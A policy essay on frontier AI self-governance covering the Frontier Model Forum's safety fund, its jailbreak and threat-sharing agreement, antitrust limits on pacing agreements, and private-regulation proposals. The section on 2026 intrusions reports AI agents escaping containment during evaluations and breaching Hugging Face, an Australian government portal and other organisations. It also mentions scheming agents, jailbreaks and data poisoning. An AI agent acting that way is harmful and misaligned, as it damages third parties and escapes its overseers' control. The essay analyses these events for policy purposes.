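The Forum also funds outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a fund of more than $10 million that dates from October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the four founding companies as donors, along with four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk), Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. It doesn't list Amazon or Meta.

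The fund has made two rounds of grants. For the first, which began in April 2024, it approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition, and asked them for new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited support to research on deployed versions of models. Under that rule, no grant could pay for independent research on a model before its release, when a bad result could still stop the launch.

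The second round was an open competition for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Over 100 applicants entered, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* in December 2025 named 11 winners. They shared more than $5 million, or about $450,000 each on average, which is enough to fund a small team for a year or two.

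The California Institute of Technology received money for a system to detect biological threats that mimic known proteins. SecureBio is building tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is developing monitors for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues aims its users did not give it. At least four of the 11 project titles refer to benchmarks or evaluations, the subject the founders had put first.

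Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had "allocated more than $10 million" for research and evaluations. That figure matches the size of the whole fund, including the philanthropists' share, and the Forum's page still refers to remaining money. He was presumably counting all the money set aside, which is more than researchers have received.

The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The companies don't seem to have planned to change administrators, but the Forum then began managing the fund directly instead of handing it to another outside organisation.

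The change makes the fund less independent. A researcher who wanted to show that a member's safeguards fail could previously apply to Meridian, which had no AI product to protect, but now applies to the Forum, whose board the six companies control. There is no sign that the Forum has turned anyone down for this reason, and it announced a grant to Faculty AI for automated red-teaming on biological risks, which could well produce unwelcome findings. But applicants know who is paying, and some may choose less critical topics without anyone asking them to.

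The 2025 grants are a poor test of the new arrangement because the calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge. The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on "urgent bottlenecks", and the Forum will presumably decide what is urgent. The Forum could restore much of the lost independence by letting outside reviewers choose the grantees and publishing their names.

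### The library of evaluations

The Forum has done some of the work on best practices, standards and research that its founders promised. The clearest gap is the public library of evaluations and benchmarks, which was supposed to come first but is still missing from the Forum's list of publications three years later.

The nearest substitutes for a working library of tests are descriptions of tests. The Forum has published taxonomies that sort evaluations into types, and its cyber report has an appendix with more than 40 entries on published evaluations and benchmarks (CyberGym appears twice). The appendix is a useful reading list, but a working library would let an outsider run the same test on two companies' models and compare the results, which is difficult today even for members. The Forum also lists nine public cyber benchmarks that its members have cited, without claiming that the list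 is complete. Seven are listed with only one member, and none with more than three. Companies also give models different tools and prompts during tests, so two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described the wider problem that developers reported results on narrow, idiosyncratic sets of safety benchmarks, and nobody could ensure that they all used the same ones. In response, the Stanford University researchers ran 24 models through five public benchmarks on risks such as fraud, harassment and violence. Their collection doesn't cover the most dangerous capabilities, but it shows that a university group could build a public suite of the general kind the founders had promised.

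A fully public library would carry risks. If developers train on the questions, a model's score becomes a poor measure of its abilities, and a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge could itself be dangerous. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in CyBench, one of the two benchmarks on the Forum's list that three members had cited, and Meserole told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were close to the point where they could no longer measure progress.

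The Forum could still publish results while keeping the questions secret, as Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, already does. By November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 17 benchmarks and had 78 reports on individual models. The Forum would be well placed to run something similar because its members build many of the most important models, but they would have to accept public rankings that put some of them at the bottom.

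In late 2026 the Forum released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get past a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum wants companies to use the same scale, was taking comments on the draft until 21 December, and advised against relying on it before then.

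## How competing companies share safety information, and the limits antitrust law sets

A common scale for rating jailbreaks is most useful to companies that tell one another which jailbreaks they have found. Suppose one company finds a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Rivals train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the same prompt may well work on those models too. If the company warns its rivals, they can all fix the flaw before many people hear of it. If every company did this, each would learn of far more flaws than it could find by itself.

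A company benefits only from the warnings it receives, and it takes risks by sending its own. A useful description of a flaw may reveal trade secrets about how the company trains or filters its model. A written warning also proves that the company knew about the flaw on a certain date, which anyone the model later harmed could use as evidence in a lawsuit. If the warning leaked, customers might conclude that the company's model was less safe than a rival's, even if the rival had found the same flaw and kept quiet.

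The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that uncertainty about what the law allows makes the problem worse. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related problem with vague definitions. A company that can't tell which dangerous capabilities a reporting system covers may report too much to avoid blame, or too little for fear that a particular report will fall outside the system's legal protections.

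### The agreement of March 2025

In July 2023, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum promised a secure way to exchange information, and the Forum took 20 months to produce one. On 28 March 2025, it said in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members, the same six as today, had signed the agreement.

The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also tried preliminary briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. This was an easy test because both companies had already decided to publish.

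The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a group that is trying to break in, or the technical traces it leaves.
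- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and says that it "enables" the signatories to share information. Its descriptions mention no obligation for members to pass on what they find, so a company that discovered a severe flaw and told nobody would apparently still be complying with the agreement.

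Information that members share stays among them, and they may use it only to make frontier AI safer and more secure. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including safety evaluations, better safeguards, safety research and repairs to a company's own systems. For example, a member could use a rival's warning to train its own model to refuse a dangerous request, but not to advertise how unsafe the rival's model is.

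These restrictions ease worries about trade secrets and reputation more than worries about liability, because a private promise of confidentiality generally doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over documents.

Confidentiality also disadvantages outsiders. A university researcher who studies jailbreaks gets nothing from the exchange, and neither does a hospital that runs its booking system on a member's model. The founders had promised to include governments, but by May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with them.

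### A year of sharing without numbers

The Frontier Model Forum first reported on the results on 16 February 2026, according to the dates on its *FMF Information Sharing* page. Its *Progress Update* said members had successfully shared all the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this had helped them improve the safety and security of their models. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

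The most concrete result concerned dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask, such as how a toxin works. The Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance on how models should answer such prompts, along with datasets for testing them. It said it hoped to publish more about these later in the year.

The update contains no counts. An outsider can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged, whether one company sent most of them, or how quickly members fixed any flaws. The May brief reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but doesn't identify one. The Forum could publish the number of warnings, the number of members that sent at least one, and the typical repair time without revealing any flaws. Without such figures, outsiders must rely on the claims of an organisation that the six companies fund and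 control.

The members have probably shared something useful, since they built a legal and technical system for sharing information and used it to produce joint guidance. Whether they share embarrassing information is much less clear. A company risks little by sharing a collection of jailbreaks, especially if hobbyists have already posted many of them online, but it would risk far more by telling five rivals that it had lost control of a model in testing.

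In February the Forum also said it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Wider sharing matters because an attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model, and non-members such as xAI get no warnings through the Forum. But every new participant makes a leak more likely, and existing members may become less candid as the group grows. In May the Forum was still working on the expansion and described the exchange up to then as a pilot among its members.

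### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, and from incident response, in which people try to contain the damage. People often use "information sharing" more broadly, to cover anything a company tells anyone about a safety problem.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
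|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually before anything has gone wrong | After an incident, within a set period | While the incident is under way |
| Direction | Among all the participants | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Parties | Companies, researchers and governments | Companies and regulators or oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |
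| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Letting authorities see what is happening | Containment and repair |

If an AI agent escapes from a test into a hospital's network, its developer can respond by shutting the agent down and helping the hospital recover. It can report the incident by notifying the responsible authority, usually because a law requires it. It can share information by telling other developers which weakness in the test let the agent out. A company could do any one of these without the other two.

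The Frontier Model Forum works only on sharing information. Two days after publishing the brief, it presented slides with the same title at a NIST workshop and said in them that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

It argues that governments' reporting rules should define reportable incidents narrowly, leave near misses and minor anomalies to voluntary channels, and set deadlines that give companies time to investigate. It also argues that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't accidentally create a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

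The Forum's argument has some merit. If every warning to a rival led to a regulatory filing, companies would soon have lawyers approve each warning, and a regulator who received thousands of trivial reports might miss the serious one. But near misses are often the best evidence that a serious accident is coming, and under the Forum's division, a regulator would see them only if companies chose to share them. The Forum's members would have to file the reports themselves, so they benefit directly from a narrow definition of what must be reported.

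O'Brien and colleagues proposed a larger role for government, in which a coordinator inside the US government would receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, some submitted voluntarily and some required by law. The coordinator would pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences before the information became public. For example, if a developer found that an unreleased model could break into a common industrial control system, power station operators could get a warning in time to act. O'Brien and colleagues named the Forum as one of several bodies that could develop a common vocabulary for the reports.

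A legislature could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report serious incidents and barring regulators from using voluntarily shared warnings against the companies that gave them.

### Evidence of distillation

Sharing could also help companies counter adversarial distillation, which Meserole raised with Congress and which involves training a model on a rival's outputs without permission. A company may notice thousands of accounts asking its model suspiciously systematic questions and close them all, but whoever ran them can then open new accounts with a competitor. If the first company described the pattern to its competitors, they could recognise it sooner.

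Such a warning might fit the agreement's category of threats, if members count mass questioning in breach of a company's terms as unauthorised access. The Forum doesn't mention distillation in its 2025 announcement, its February update or its May brief, but it reveals so little about what members exchange that they could have shared evidence of distillation without the Forum saying so.

By September, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about certain threats. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the threats included loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological dangers, and attempts by Chinese companies to exfiltrate data. The last category may cover distillation. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the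 proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.

Distillation is harder for rivals to discuss than a jailbreak, because it is a commercial problem as well as a safety problem. Someone who copies a model cheaply may leave out its safeguards and may also take the developer's customers. If the members exchange technical signs of copying and each decides for itself whom to cut off, the legal risk is probably modest. If they agree on a list of companies that none of them will serve, they come close to a boycott, and antitrust law has long been strict about boycotts organised by competitors.

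### What competitors may not agree on

The main American law limiting what competitors can share is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons behind them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output. For example, two bakeries that agree to bake fewer loaves can't defend the agreement by arguing that eating less bread is healthier, even though either bakery could lawfully decide on its own to bake less.

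Telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't restrict output, because each company still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. If the same companies agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers lose products they might otherwise have been able to buy. Even if the motive is the same, the agreement to wait looks much more like the bakers' agreement.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, compares warnings about specific vulnerabilities to the cybersecurity exchanges that officials already accept, but places talks about model capabilities and release timing closer to what antitrust law prohibits. This makes capabilities of concern the most delicate category in the Forum's agreement, because a company that warns its rivals that an unreleased model can find unknown software flaws also tells them how advanced the model is. The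 limits on how members may use shared information presumably exist partly for this reason.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a case in which an association of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results.

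Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers must also consider that it might spend years in court, owe damages of three times the loss, and face lawsuits from state attorneys general, who needn't follow federal policy.

Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the antitrust risk is low, but there is little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement to stop carries much more antitrust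 risk. In a middle version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

A pause needs commitments, checks and penalties to work, but a plaintiff would use these to prove that the companies had an agreement.

Companies that want to cooperate on safety have several sources of guidance or protection, all of them partial:

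- In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They had in mind technical details such as the signature of an attack, and not prices or business plans.
- A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge it.
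- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. Holland & Knight call its protection for pacing agreements partial.

The agencies once had broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which included safety zones for certain arrangements. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one by the time the comment period closed in May.

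New guidance would help, but it only describes how an agency intends to enforce antitrust law. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs can still sue, and only Congress can create a new exemption.

### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). As one step, he proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging", and wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

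Two days later, however, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks, and that the three companies needed no waiver to do so.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke at Georgetown University on the same day as Lehane. He said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In his view, companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers against new competitors, and "everyone should be deeply suspicious about this". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, had made a similar complaint two days earlier, writing that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules while protected by a waiver.

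Ferguson has reason to worry, because incumbents with permission to meet privately could make safety rules more expensive than they need to be, and smaller competitors had feared the cost of such rules since 2023. A waiver limited to, say, sharing dangerous-capability test results would give incumbents much less opportunity to do this. But it isn't clear that the industry wanted something so limited. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

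Amodei and Lehane disagreed less than it might seem. Lehane was defending talks about safety, which, according to Asianet Newsable, did not appear to concern a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Existing law probably allows such talks if the companies don't discuss prices or launch plans. Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of development, which carry a much greater legal risk.

Most of the officials who said no exemption was necessary were likewise talking about ordinary safety cooperation. Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the antitrust laws don't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in September 2026, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that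 companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. None of this gives competitors official permission to agree on a slower pace.

The first lawsuit came within a week, on 18 September, when four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI). They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or meeting minutes. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' endorsements as acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

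The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that public approval of an essay amounts to an agreement, but the suit could still make companies more cautious. Lawyers may well advise chief executives to say less in public about safety cooperation, which would leave outsiders knowing even less about it.

The Banks–Schiff proposal would protect the sharing of warnings but, as reported, would not cover an agreement on the pace of development. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation along these lines, including speed limits on the use of AI to build more advanced AI. Companies can exchange warnings on their own, but they would need the government's help to set a common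 pace without antitrust risk.

### The intrusions of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 gave the companies important safety information to share. *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's review of September, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed failures to contain their models, some of which reached live systems.

In the best-documented intrusion, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published detailed reports on 26 August.

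Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations involved went back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

| Whose agents | Outside system | When they entered | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Three organisations | During evaluations dating back to April | 30 July, by Anthropic |
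| OpenAI's | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | 23 September, by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
| OpenAI's | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |

Days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies.

In two of the three cases in the table, the public first heard from the victim's side. The Australian public waited about three months, but that doesn't prove OpenAI hid anything. Fladgate does not say when OpenAI discovered the intrusion or when it told the Australian government. If the company learned of it only in September, its monitoring was poor, but if it knew in June, it was slow to tell the public, whatever it told officials privately.

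None of these accounts shows that a member used the Forum's channel to warn the others. Fladgate does not mention the channel, and neither do the reports of Lehane's talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Forum published its February update and May brief before the June and July intrusions, so neither could cover a warning about them. A confidential warning would leave few public traces, so OpenAI may still have warned the other five members within hours of its discovery on 20 July.

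The companies' next steps suggest that the channel did not meet all their needs. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* dates Lehane's remarks to 15 September, so talks that had lasted "several weeks" probably began in August, after the Hugging Face attack. Those reports name only three of the Forum's six members. Fladgate adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's commercially available models. Such a contract would let each company look for flaws in the other's models itself instead of waiting for the other to volunteer them, as it must under the Forum's agreement.

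Even prompt use of the channel would not have helped the victims, because the Forum restricted sharing to its members, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was one. They needed to hear directly from the developer. Antitrust law did not prevent that, because telling a victim about a break-in involves no agreement with a competitor.

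## The argument that self-governance can come before statute or replace it

The more careful defenders of self-governance, whether as a precursor to statute or a substitute for it, want something stronger than the Forum, so the weaknesses of the Forum's warning channel are not enough to decide whether either idea is right. The two ideas should be judged separately, because a company's method of testing models may be very useful to a future regulator even if nobody should trust the company to act on the results.

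### What a regulator needs from industry first

The precursor claim comes from Anderljung and colleagues, who thought self-regulation insufficient by itself but useful for "building the infrastructure necessary for formal regulation".

In 2023 there was no reliable test for dangerous capabilities. Experts mostly picked an undesirable behaviour and tried to provoke it with improvised techniques, so two teams could examine the same model and disagree. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to try out better practices with academics and civil society. Good practices could become national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements.

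| Step | What the state does | What it needs from industry first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Brings together developers, safety experts, academics and consumer representatives | Practices that developers have tried on real models, and tests that give consistent results |
| Visibility | Invites or requires disclosure, orders audits and protects whistleblowers | Records of what each model can do and how the company built it |
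| Voluntary certification | Encourages outside bodies to assess companies | Companies that will let an assessor in |
| Supervision | Investigates companies and penalises breaches | Standards clear enough to show when a company has broken them, and reports of serious accidents |
| Licensing | Decides who may deploy a frontier model, and perhaps who may train one | Tests reliable enough to justify refusing permission |

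The steps need not follow this exact order, since Anderljung and colleagues treat several of them as options that a government could combine. The last column also lists some needs that they imply but do not state.

Mistakes become more serious further down the table. A certifier that relies on a poor test gives a company a badge it doesn't deserve, while a licensing agency that relies on the same test may ban a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Anderljung and colleagues would allow an assistant that helps design vaccines to be released with strong safeguards, even if it could also predict which pathogens would escape those vaccines. They would not allow the release of an assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. An agency would need very good tests to tell these two assistants apart.

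They would consider licensing development as well as release, because a thief could steal an unreleased model and a company might use one internally long before launch. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft already needs a special certificate to test it, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. A licence to train a frontier model might require the developer to protect the weights and assess the risks before training starts. To write those conditions, the state would need to know what good model security looks like, and in 2023 the developers knew the most about that.

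Anderljung and colleagues also warned that regulating too early could lock in bad rules and burden safety research. This worry is reasonable, but waiting gives the industry a lot of influence over the timetable. If developers are slow to produce tests, the state must wait longer for standards. A legislature that decided in 2023 to wait for the Forum's library of evaluations, or for its members to agree on what counts as "significant" help to an attacker, would still be waiting.

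Schuett and colleagues suggest that a legislature start by requiring developers to follow broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how they do so, and urgently build the state's expertise. The requirements can become more specific as the regulator learns. For example, the law might require only adequate testing for dangerous capabilities in the first year, then specify which test to use a few years later.

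This plan assumes that regulators can judge whether a company's practice is adequate before they know enough to write a detailed rule. They plausibly can, just as a building inspector can spot a bad staircase without being able to design a good one. If the assumption is wrong, the company effectively sets its own rule, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might then be better from the start.

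Under their plan, industry practice has to come before detailed rules, but a law can be passed first. This gives self-governance a smaller role than the precursor claim first suggests.

### Ball's licensed private bodies

Those who argue that self-governance can replace statute, rather than only come before it, have to explain why a government agency should not take over once the standards exist. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes a detailed case for using competing private bodies instead. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom and the Mercatus Center, two American policy organisations.

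Under his proposal, a legislature would set up a commission. A federal commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with members chosen by Congress and the president. The commission would license private organisations that had technical and legal credibility and could show they were independent of the industry. Each organisation would publish its own safety and security standards and audit its client companies once a year. Developers would not have to join, and those that did could choose among the licensed organisations.

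In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort liability (being sued for injuries and losses) when someone else misused its model. If a criminal used a certified model to trick a pensioner out of her savings, she could sue the criminal, who may have no money, but not the developer, even if a jury would have found its safeguards careless.

The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from the developer's own use of its model. Ball's example of the second exception is a model that escapes from a company's secure environment and harms outsiders. This is close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026, so a certificate would probably not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over that attack. Ball would also accept weaker versions of the protection, such as one that covers only harms below $500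 million in property damage.

Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to other technologies on which much of the economy depends. People defrauded over the telephone, for example, can't sue the telephone company. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise write the first safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. The comparison has some force, but as Ball acknowledges, many of the industries that enjoy this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. Under his proposal, AI developers would get the protection by earning a certificate, so much depends on how hard the certificate is to earn.

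Developers could all choose the most lenient body, but the commission's power to revoke a body's licence gives them a reason to avoid lax ones. Suppose companies A and B both choose a body they know to be lax, and B's model then causes a major harm. If the commission revoked the body's licence, every company the body had certified would lose its protection, including A, whose own models had caused no harm.

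This is clever, but the commission might not dare to use it. There are so few frontier developers that one body could easily certify most of them, and revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the mechanism a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct, so a body that is slightly too lenient is unlikely to lose its licence. He also doesn't specify whether companies would lose their protection for harms that had already happened. If they kept it, company A could find another certifier and carry on.

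Ball's proposal would need a statute, because an industry can't create a public commission by agreement or take away a stranger's right to sue. He would replace rule-writing by the state and deny the commission any broad power to make rules. But the state would still authorize certifiers, investigate them and remove the bad ones. His proposal is therefore a form of co-regulation, despite the word "private" in its title.

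The Forum could not get a licence in its present form, because the companies control its board and it doesn't audit anyone. Ball cites it as an example of a neutral body that can help companies exchange sensitive information. The Forum may well favour neither Google nor OpenAI, but a certifier would also have to be neutral between the companies and the public.

His scheme is voluntary, so the more companies fear being sued, the more attractive certification is. If courts decided that developers are not liable when customers misuse their models, no developer would need the protection certification offers, and few would pay for the audits.

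### Regulatory markets

Much of this comes from an earlier proposal. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) also argue that governments should license private regulators that compete for clients. They revised the paper for a law journal in 2026. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, also contributed to the 2023 paper on frontier regulation. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

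In their version, participation would be mandatory. They give the example of testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license red-teamers whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. Developers could then choose among them on price and efficiency. A red-teamer that overlooked dangers to keep its clients happy could lose its licence.

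| | Ball's private governance | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes |
| Who decides how safe is safe enough? | Mainly each private body, subject to the commission's review | The government, which sets the outcomes |
| What does a developer get? | Protection from lawsuits over misuse by others | A choice of regulator |
| What happens to a lax regulator? | It loses its licence and its clients lose their protection | The government restricts, suspends or revokes its licence |

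The second row matters most. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), distinguishes the idea from self-regulation on this point, because the government, not the regulated company, would decide what regulation must achieve. Ball moves partway toward this when he suggests that lawmakers could set specific targets, such as a maximum number of incidents, once they have better data.

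Hadfield and Clark insist on public goals because they think many safety questions are political. In 1836 a private body, the Franklin Institute, produced safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Its private role raised no great problem for democracy, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But people disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

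This objection applies to the Forum too. When a member decides that a model gives a novice hacker some help but not "significant" help, it decides how much risk to impose on hospitals and banks that never agreed to it. A better test would measure the help more accurately, but someone would still have to decide how much help is too much.

Hadfield and Clark don't expect ordinary standards bodies to solve this. They point out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, has a business set its own objectives for things such as fairness and document its progress toward them. This leaves the business to decide what fairness requires. The voluntary standard that INCITS is developing for frontier models could have the same weakness if it requires developers to set thresholds without specifying how strict they should be.

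### Self-regulation with a threat behind it

Much of the theory behind arrangements like these comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades and advises. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

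The enforcement pyramid is widest at the bottom, where regulators use persuasion, because most cases should end there. Starting with punishment wastes money and makes willing companies defensive, but unwilling companies will ignore a regulator that can only persuade. Companies listen to advice partly because they know punishment can follow.

Ayres and Braithwaite applied the same idea to whole industries. A government can start by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it can move to enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules but the government approves and enforces them. The next steps are ordinary regulation, with less and less discretion about whether to punish.

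If a developer promised in its safety framework to test every new model for cyber risks, then skipped the tests to meet a launch date, a regulator with a full enforcement pyramid could ask for an explanation, order the tests, fine the company and, if nothing else worked, stop the launch. When the White House announced its voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, the United States had little beyond the first of these steps for frontier models.

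Scholars of regulation commonly conclude that self-regulation works best under a credible threat of law, when companies believe the state will step in if they fail. A threat from a minister or senator is credible only if the state has the legal power to act, enough information to know when to act, and the money and will to do it.

Hadfield and Clark describe two cases in which legal liability or effective government oversight was missing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies told investors how safe securities were. The agencies were legally protected from liability for mistaken ratings, and the government did not formally oversee them. Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported. Both cases fit the theory, but two failures can't show how often self-regulation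 succeeds when the threat is real. The chemical and nuclear industries offer a fuller test.

The example of the rating agencies should also worry supporters of Ball's proposal. His certifiers would likewise depend on fees or donations and vouch for products that few outsiders can examine, and their clients would have legal protection. The difference is that a commission could shut a certifier down, but that would matter little if the commission were as poorly funded as the aviation regulator.

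The threat of federal regulation for American AI companies has varied. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on very large models, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. By mid-2025, Hadfield and Clark thought federal legislation unlikely, although nearly every state had introduced bills on some aspect of AI. For much of this period, the more believable threat of regulation came from the states and the European Union, whose AI Act already contained duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

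A threat can also lead companies to regulate themselves just enough to make it go away. The pyramid deals with this only if the regulator keeps watching after the companies publish their promises.

### Speed

Supporters of private rules say that legislatures are too slow for AI. Ball estimates that an expensive capability will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, and notes that developers adjust their models almost weekly. He also points out that several laws and proposals identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. When developers began to get large improvements from further training after the main training run, some models that were plainly at the frontier fell outside those definitions. A private body could correct such a definition in weeks rather than the years a legislature might take.

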